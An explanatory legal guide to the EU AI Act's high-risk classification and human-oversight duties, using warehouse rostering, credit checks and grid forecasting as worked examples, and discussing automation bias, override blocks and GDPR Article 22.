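The AI Act's high-risk area of law enforcement covers systems for public authorities or for others acting on their behalf. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law obliges it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk in this area. A company that screens its own supplier invoices for fraud has even less connection with law enforcement.

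### Warehouse tasks and staff shifts

The employment area includes AI systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or on personal traits or characteristics (point 4(b)). Under this wording, warehouse software is high-risk if it gives the most urgent orders to the workers who have picked fastest in the past.

The answer is less clear if the software sends each order to the nearest worker. A worker's location is behaviour only in a loose sense, and using it does not involve judging how the person works. The system is therefore probably outside the category, as long as it does not also keep a record of who moves quickly. Assigning pallets to people with a forklift licence is also open to interpretation, because a qualification could count as a personal characteristic.

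A demand forecast can affect individual workers through the staff roster. Suppose a shop needs one employee for every 50 customers. The software forecasts 300 customers for Saturday, so the shop schedules six people without the software evaluating any of them. If the forecast then drops to 250 and the software cancels the shift of the person with the lowest sales per hour, it bases a decision on individual performance. Point 4(b) refers to tasks rather than shifts, but it also covers decisions affecting the terms of the working relationship and the evaluation of workers' performance. The part of the software that chooses the person is therefore very likely high-risk.

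Whether the forecast is also high-risk is open to interpretation. The Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It would exclude components that are genuinely separable, are put into service independently and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. If a vendor sells a single package that uses sales data to choose who works on Saturday, the whole package is probably high-risk. If a manager looks up the forecast in the ordering system and writes the roster by hand, the forecast probably is not high-risk, because its purpose is to order stock.

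The hardest case is an automatic link between separate forecasting and rostering systems. In the example, a planner who raised the forecast back to 300 would save somebody's shift, although the forecast does not determine whose. A company can more easily argue that the forecast falls outside the category if the forecasting system was built to manage stock and works without the roster than if its provider advertises it for scheduling staff.

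### Override logs that evaluate reviewers

Point 4(b) also covers AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. An AI system that scores planners on the quality of their overrides is therefore high-risk, even though the forecasting software that recorded the overrides is not. The same applies to a system that ranks invoice reviewers by how many planted errors they catch. Companies could easily miss this, because they usually start logging this data to measure the software's accuracy.

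Some uses of the log depend on interpretation:

- A spreadsheet that calculates each planner's forecast value added probably is not an AI system, because it infers nothing.
- An AI system that finds the product groups in which overrides do harm does not have to evaluate anyone. But if one planner handles a whole group, a score for the group is in effect a score for the planner.
- Zalando's ranking of overrides by expected profit evaluated prices, not managers. If the software also predicted the quality of a discount from the manager's past record, it would be evaluating the manager as well.

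If a vendor advertises a dashboard that scores reviewers, evaluating workers is part of the product's intended purpose. If the vendor supplies only the review log and the customer builds an AI system to score its staff, the customer becomes the provider of that system.

### Credit checks on sole traders

Annex III also includes AI systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems that detect financial fraud (point 5(b)). A seller might use such a system before it allows a customer to pay 30 days after delivery. Point 5(b) appears to cover this kind of trade credit because its wording is not limited to banks. It does not cover checks on limited companies, which are not natural persons.

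A self-employed plumber is harder to classify. The European Commission considers sole traders natural persons in relation to their commercial activity, which suggests that a credit check on the plumber is high-risk. But in one of its examples, a system scores the owner of a business that has no legal identity of its own, and the Commission considers the system outside the high-risk category if it uses only business data. The two statements are hard to reconcile because the plumber and the business are legally the same person. Relying on the example is risky until the Commission clarifies the point, and the example does not apply if the software also uses data on the plumber's private loans.

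When the owner of a limited company guarantees its loan, the Commission regards the company as the main beneficiary, so it does not count a check on the owner as a high-risk use.

Invoice screening normally does not involve a credit check, because the company is paying the supplier, not lending to it. If the software stops a payment because a sole trader's bank details have changed, it is detecting fraud, which the exception covers. If the company also uses the software to set the trader's credit limit, the exception probably does not cover that use. Under the Commission's general rule, evaluating natural persons can bring a system into scope even if such evaluation is only one of its purposes.

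### Forecasts and safety in energy and water supply

A system that forecasts electricity demand comes closer to being covered by the oversight rules than one that forecasts demand for chairs. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission's draft guidelines would apply point 2 only where the intended user is an organisation that a member state has identified as a critical entity, although the wording of point 2 does not include that limit.

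The draft gives examples on both sides of the line.

| AI system | High-risk, according to the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor that monitors pressure in drinking water pipes | Yes | Safety component in water supply |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes | Safety component in water supply |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes | Supports critical functions |
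| Energy demand forecast for optimising the grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, supervised by a person | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Prediction of maintenance needs for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |

The Commission's example of forecasting grid imbalances is the least convincing. The Commission accepts that an error in this forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, yet sees no direct link to harm. Since the July amendment, the Act expressly treats AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. An electricity company with no independent safeguard against a wrong forecast should therefore not assume that the example applies to it.

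### Why a human decision at the end is not enough

According to the European Commission, classification under Annex III depends on whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement does not change that purpose. Human supervision therefore cannot be the reason the grid forecast falls outside the high-risk category. Software that ranks warehouse workers by speed and proposes one for each order remains high-risk even if a shift leader confirms every choice.

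This is the Commission's interpretation, but the Act's structure supports it. The definition of an AI system includes software that only makes recommendations, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If adding a reviewer took a system out of the high-risk category, a company could avoid the oversight rules by having someone click "accept", without showing that the person could catch an error.

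Human involvement can still matter under Article 6(3), which exempts some systems even though their use is listed in Annex III. The provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of these:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by making a finished text clearer
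- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks the data for a decision does more than a narrow procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision. The exemption will therefore rarely cover the usual arrangement, in which software makes a proposal and a person accepts or changes it. A system that reads shift requests and sorts them by date might qualify, but one that proposes which requests to refuse probably would not.

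Invoice checking is not a listed use, so invoice software does not need the Article 6(3) exemption, even though reading invoices and finding duplicates closely resemble the Commission's examples of procedural tasks. A provider cannot use this exemption for a system that is high-risk under Annex I.

### The bar on profiling and the duty to document

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Software therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption if it assigns orders by each worker's speed, scores reviewers on their overrides or rates a sole trader's ability to pay.

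One of the Commission's examples resembles the override log. A company uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from its earlier ones, and the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Finding unusual decisions could qualify for the exemption on its own, but evaluating the recruiters is profiling, which rules out the exemption. In another example, a system looks for inconsistencies in eligibility checks that public officials have completed. It can qualify because it does not propose outcomes for live cases or evaluate staff, for instance in annual appraisals. By the same reasoning, a company that wants to learn from unusual overrides should keep the analysis separate from staff appraisals.

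A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission expects the assessment to state the system's intended purpose, the listed use it falls under and the exemption that applies, and to explain why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can ask for this document, and can penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The July amendment reduced the information required for registration but kept both duties. Neither duty applies to ordinary forecasting or invoice software, which needs no exemption.

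### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, such as software that assigns warehouse tasks by individual speed, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

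Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system meets this condition if its provider first sold or put into service a unit of the same type and model before that date. A provider that launched a rostering system in 2026 could therefore sell it unchanged to a new customer in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

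This transitional rule may help less with software built on language models, which providers update often. Correcting an on-screen spelling mistake is clearly not a significant change in design. The regulation does not settle whether replacing the underlying model is one, though it might be, especially if the new model weighs workers' records differently.

### What applies to other AI systems

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. When it took effect in February 2025, it required companies to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union relaxed this requirement because it had proved a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to take measures to help their staff and others who operate AI systems for them develop AI literacy. The measures should take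 account of people's knowledge and experience and of how the company uses the system, but the company does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The Act does not prescribe a training course. An employer could, for example, explain to invoice reviewers what a confidence score covers, and to planners which promotions a forecast already includes. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

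Article 4 does not require a person to approve a forecast or an invoice. Other parts of the Act, including its bans on certain practices and its rules on marking AI-generated content, can still apply to systems that are not high-risk. EU data protection law also applies when a company processes personal data, which can include the names in an override log even if the company analyses them without AI.

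## What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act lists what the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do while it is running, and Article 26 requires the company using the system to choose suitable people to oversee it. Suppose the warehouse software from the earlier example, which assigns orders by each worker's past picking speed, is high-risk. One supervisor oversees the 600 assignments it makes in an eight-hour shift.

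### The purpose of oversight

Oversight under Article 14 must prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The article singles out risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, shows no changes made by that month's amendment.

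The warehouse software might send heavy orders to its fastest picker for six straight hours, until she injures her back. It might also keep urgent orders, which carry a bonus, from a worker who is slower because of a disability. Neither problem necessarily costs the company money, at least at first. A supervisor who changed assignments only to ship more orders would therefore fail to serve the purpose of Article 14, even if every change increased output. The earlier rule for choosing which invoices to review has the same limitation, because it counts only the company's own losses.

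### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the deployer

The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the software where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must settle on the measures before it sells the system or puts it into service.

In the warehouse, the provider could build a button that moves an order to another worker, and a warning that appears when someone has lifted heavy goods for two hours. The provider cannot decide how many supervisors work on a Saturday, but its instructions could limit each supervisor to 40 workers. A warehouse operator that put one supervisor in charge of 120 would then breach Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions.

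### Five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable the overseers to do. The right-hand column applies them to the warehouse.

| Ability | What the supervisor needs to see or do |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that the software measures speed but not fatigue, and notice when one worker's share of heavy orders jumps |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Keep in mind during the shift, and not only in training, that a plausible assignment may be wrong |
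| (c) Interpret the output correctly | See why the software chose this worker, and know that a score of 90 refers to speed and not to suitability |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Give the order to someone else, or withdraw an assignment already sent |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt the assignments and switch to a safe substitute |

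The provider has to enable all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the supervisor does not need to follow the software's mathematics. A useful explanation can be short. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, recommends counterfactuals in a non-binding guide for companies. These explanations state what would have led to a different result. For example, the warehouse screen could show that Ben would have received the order if Anna had already lifted more than 500 kg that day. A supervisor who knows that Anna also unloaded a lorry by hand can then tell that the software is missing this fact.

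Whether a supervisor can reverse an assignment depends on when they see it. If the software sends an order straight to a worker's headset, the supervisor may see it only after the worker has lifted the load. Withdrawing a badly allocated bonus order still helps an hour later, but if a lift has injured the worker's back, withdrawing the order can't undo the injury. The software should therefore hold back physically risky assignments until someone has looked at them.

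Stopping the system has to leave it in a safe state. In a warehouse, pressing a stop button could create a new danger if it left 40 people and several forklifts without instructions. AESIA recommends a way to deactivate the system immediately and a continuity plan for the work it supports. In the warehouse, supervisors could use a list to assign orders by time of arrival and limit how much each person lifts. Supervisors who have never practised with the list may hesitate to press the button.

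### Competence, training, authority and support

The July amendment also left the deployer's duties unchanged. They are the same in the European Commission's *Article 26* and in the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not define these terms, so their meaning depends on the work.

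A competent supervisor knows which orders are heavy and which workers have medical restrictions. Training should cover the faults of the specific software in use. AESIA recommends testing what people have learned and paying special attention to training when the provider releases a new version. Authority means the supervisor can move an order without asking a manager whose bonus depends on output. Support includes enough time and someone to call when the supervisor does not understand what is on the screen.

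Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, but several other duties affect oversight:

- The deployer has to monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use poses a risk in the sense of the Act, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use.
- It has to ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative. If one worker has a faulty scanner, the software will mistake the scanner's delays for the worker's.
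- It has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them and unless other law provides otherwise.
- As an employer, it has to inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. Workers who know how the software assigns orders can report problems that the supervisor can't see.

Under Article 27, a seller that uses a high-risk system to check the credit of sole traders must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, and describe in that assessment how people will oversee it. The warehouse does not need this assessment because it is a private company that provides no public service.

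### No duty to approve every assignment

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They may be able to do this by watching for anomalies, checking selected cases and stepping in. The article contains no general rule that a person must approve each output.

The Act requires individual verification for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately. The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the second check as disproportionate. The rule does not cover warehouse assignments or payments, where a second signature comes from accounting controls.

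AESIA's advice is stricter than the Act. Its guide says a person usually needs to validate each action of a high-risk system, even if there are many, and advises against relying on later correction because the harm may be hard to undo. But AESIA also acknowledges in the guide that intervening in every action is often impossible at high volume. In the warehouse, a reviewer with 600 approvals to make would have 48 seconds for each and no time for anything else. The advice suits the guide's examples, an insulin dose and a grant of social aid, better than it suits orders for batteries and garden hoses.

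### Two supervisors on the same shift

A supervisor opens the screen every hour, sees that 75 work assignments are ready and clicks "approve all". After an eight-hour shift, the log records human approval of 600 assignments, but the supervisor has not seen who is lifting what and could not have prevented a back injury.

Another supervisor lets most of the assignments go ahead without review. The software holds back about 40 for review because they could do harm, such as a third hour of heavy lifting for the same person. For each, it shows why it chose the worker, what the worker has already lifted and who else is free. The supervisor also checks 20 of the others at random to see whether the software misses harmful ones. At two minutes each, the 60 checks take two hours. The supervisor can reassign any order without permission and can switch the whole warehouse to the substitute list.

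The second arrangement comes much closer to what Articles 14 and 26 require, although the supervisor looks at only a tenth of the assignments. Approving a batch is lawful in itself and may be sensible for harmless assignments. If the screen offers only an "approve all" button, the provider is mainly at fault for not enabling the supervisor to interpret or override single assignments. If the screen has the necessary functions but the warehouse, as the deployer, gives the supervisor ten seconds an hour to use them, the warehouse has failed to provide support.

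### Automation bias as a legal duty

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names one, and they find little in the Act's history to explain the choice. The Act does not mention the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat this as a duty to display a notice. They reject that reading because the article requires effective oversight, and nobody can know without checking whether a notice achieves that. In their view, the provider must take measures that make the bias less likely.

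A supervisor may be aware of automation bias and still approve everything at the end of a ten-hour shift. Halving the number of assignments to check could reduce the bias without teaching the supervisor anything about it. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for focusing on awareness when other measures may work better.

Emphasis on this one bias may also encourage too many overrides. To prove that it has warned people, a provider could display doubts next to every assignment. Supervisors might then change many good assignments, and the warehouse and its workers would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human mistakes in order to keep people in charge of decisions. That is a poor trade-off for a system that allocates heavy loads, since a needless override can injure someone too.

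The duty also leaves a gap by not covering systems exempt under Article 6(3). One of the conditions for that exemption relies on proper human review, which automation bias could make worthless. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider the bias before they claim the exemption.

### Who can prevent the bias

Article 14 addresses the provider, but automation bias arises at the deployer's workplace. Research has linked it to fatigue, workload, training, task complexity, accountability for the outcome and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while a deployer such as a warehouse controls the length of the shift, the number of assignments and the consequences for a supervisor who slows down the loading dock.

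Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer shares the duty to address automation bias. Article 26 does not mention the bias, but they read its requirements for competence, training and support together with Article 14. On this reading, a warehouse would have to give its supervisors enough training and support to remain aware of the bias. They call the reading plausible, not certain. It makes practical sense, because the deployer has the most influence over the bias and would otherwise have no explicit duty to address it.

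### Why the bias is hard to prove

A breach of Article 14 can lead to a substantial fine, but an authority would first have to prove it. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, so the authority would probably look for signs of the bias itself. A single missed error is weak evidence, because a supervisor who lets a heavy order through may have trusted the software too much, been distracted by a phone call, or judged the load safe.

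Psychologists usually demonstrate automation bias through experiments involving many decisions. Reconstructing a workplace for such an experiment after an accident would be slow and expensive, and courts have no standard test to use instead. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical evidence. An expert could examine the training material, the screen and the time stamps in the log. If the log recorded 75 approvals in the same second, every hour for a month, the expert could assess the oversight without knowing what the supervisor was thinking.

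The right answer is also unclear for many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers the results fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. An overseer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on fixed percentages. With so few applicants, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

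The warehouse has the same difficulty with bonus orders. A supervisor may see that older workers receive 25% fewer of them and conclude that the difference reflects their speed rather than their age. Whether the supervisor deferred to the software or made a defensible decision is partly a legal question. The physical risks are easier to judge, since the company can set a lifting limit in advance and count how often supervisors let the software assign more.

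### Can human oversight excuse a flawed system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green makes a more basic objection to oversight rules, arguing that people cannot reliably do what the rules expect of them. In his view, the rules then legitimise flawed systems, because an organisation can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the software, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the paper for the point that people and technology often interact in unexpected ways.

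Green writes about governments, but the objection also applies to the first warehouse supervisor. The 600 approvals in the log allow the company to describe the process as human-controlled, and they make the supervisor the obvious person to blame for the injury. Without them, the company would at least have to defend the software.

The AI Act addresses part of this objection. Its requirements on risk management, data and accuracy apply alongside human oversight, and a deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must suspend its use. But Article 14 does not specify how many errors overseers must catch or how a provider should measure this. A company could satisfy the other requirements on paper and still rely on a supervisor who misses most of the harmful assignments.

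Green wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Laux and Ruschemeier write that testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be ideal, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require this, given the cost. They suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of causes of this bias and remedies for it that psychologists have verified.

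### Testing supervisors with deliberate errors

AESIA's guide describes a test it calls a forced error mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether people notice them. In the guide's medical example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose.

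The warehouse could show a supervisor 200 assignments, 20 of which would overload a worker. If the supervisor rejects 12 of the 20, the catch rate is 60%. The company should also count how many of the 180 harmless assignments the supervisor rejected, because someone who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate.

The test does not show whether automation bias caused the eight misses. To find out, the company would need to have similar supervisors assign the same orders without seeing the software's proposals. If they overloaded a worker in only three of the 20 cases, the proposals would account for about five of the eight misses. Overloading puts the worker's back at risk whatever the cause, so a company that only wants to make the warehouse safer can start with the simple test.

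AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since an artificial error in live operation could lead to a real one. This is sensible where the output is an insulin dose or a heavy load. But people who know they are taking a test are likely to pay more attention, so the 60% is probably too optimistic for normal work. AESIA also recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. The company can then look for supervisors or shifts with almost no changes to the system's proposals and examine a sample of their cases.

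A test answers Green's objection only if the provider acts on a bad result. Otherwise it is one more document that makes a flawed system look safe. If supervisors still miss eight out of 20 harmful assignments after training, the provider should stop the software from proposing such assignments, for example by setting a fixed limit on lifting.

### The European standard for oversight

Companies may soon be able to follow a European standard on human oversight. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirement it covers.

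The first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its publication on 19 October 2026. Providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's December update, *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standard creates no such presumption for human oversight under Article 14.

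The oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, was then still a draft. The German standards institute's catalogue entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists 7 August as the publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry. AESIA's guide refers to Part 1 of the series for oversight, but the May draft of that part, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging.

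The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), have a faster procedure for AI standards, which they describe as exceptional and temporary. A draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, its first edition could appear sooner but without improvements suggested during the enquiry.

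According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. This focus fits Article 14 but may help less with the workload and staffing that a warehouse controls. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that companies have to update their measures as the evidence changes. They want the clause to cover all relevant biases and would prefer it to bind deployers too.

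On 27 November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### May a company block overrides it expects to be poor?

Zalando blocked discounts that its own forecasts predicted would do poorly. Article 14 does not prevent this, because setting the price of boots is not a high-risk use. The warehouse software is a high-risk use, so its overseers must be able to override it "in any particular situation". Article 14 makes no express exception for overrides that a model predicts will fail.

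Suppose the supervisor takes a heavy order away from Anna because she has complained of back pain. The software has no record of her complaint and blocks the change because it predicts a 20-minute delay to a lorry. Even if that prediction is accurate, and the software's predictions are good on average, a block that no overseer can lift is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording.

The company could reply that the provider only has to enable overrides as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and that Article 14 protects health, safety and rights, not the supervisor's discretion for its own sake. This argument is persuasive if the block prevents harm, but much weaker if it only protects output. For example, if a worker must not lift more than 10 kg for medical reasons, the system can reasonably block a supervisor from assigning a 30 kg load. The same limit should then apply to the software's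 own assignments.

A company can discourage poor overrides without preventing them. The software can show the expected delay and ask for a reason, or pass the change to a second person. Since Article 14 refers to the people to whom the company assigns oversight, a warehouse could let shift leaders propose changes and give a safety officer the final say. The officer has to be available during the shift, because an answer the next morning would come too late to override the assignment.

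A provider that builds in a permanent block risks breaching Article 14. A deployer that adds one may depart from the provider's instructions. If the change counts as a substantial modification, the deployer also becomes the provider under Article 25 (see the text in Eduverse).

These limits also affect research. The car parts retailer measured the value of overrides by ignoring them in randomly chosen stores. A warehouse with a high-risk system should not copy that design unless someone can lift the block on overrides in each case. It could instead show a warning to a random half of its supervisors and compare injuries, delays and reassignments between the two groups. The experiment would measure the effect of the warning, not the full value of overrides, but every supervisor could still override the system to protect a worker.

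### When data protection law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a separate rule that can apply even to software that is not AI. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Cancelling a worker's shifts or refusing credit to a sole trader could have such an effect, but sending a worker to another aisle hardly would.

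A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

Adding an employee at the end of an automated process does not necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice found that Article 22 could apply if a loan decision rested decisively on an automated score, even though someone at the bank had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

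The warehouse therefore needs a stricter process if it also lets the software cancel shifts. A supervisor can check a selection of ordinary assignments and correct any mistakes in the rest later. But someone should examine the worker's case and decide independently before a cancellation takes effect, unless one of the exceptions applies.
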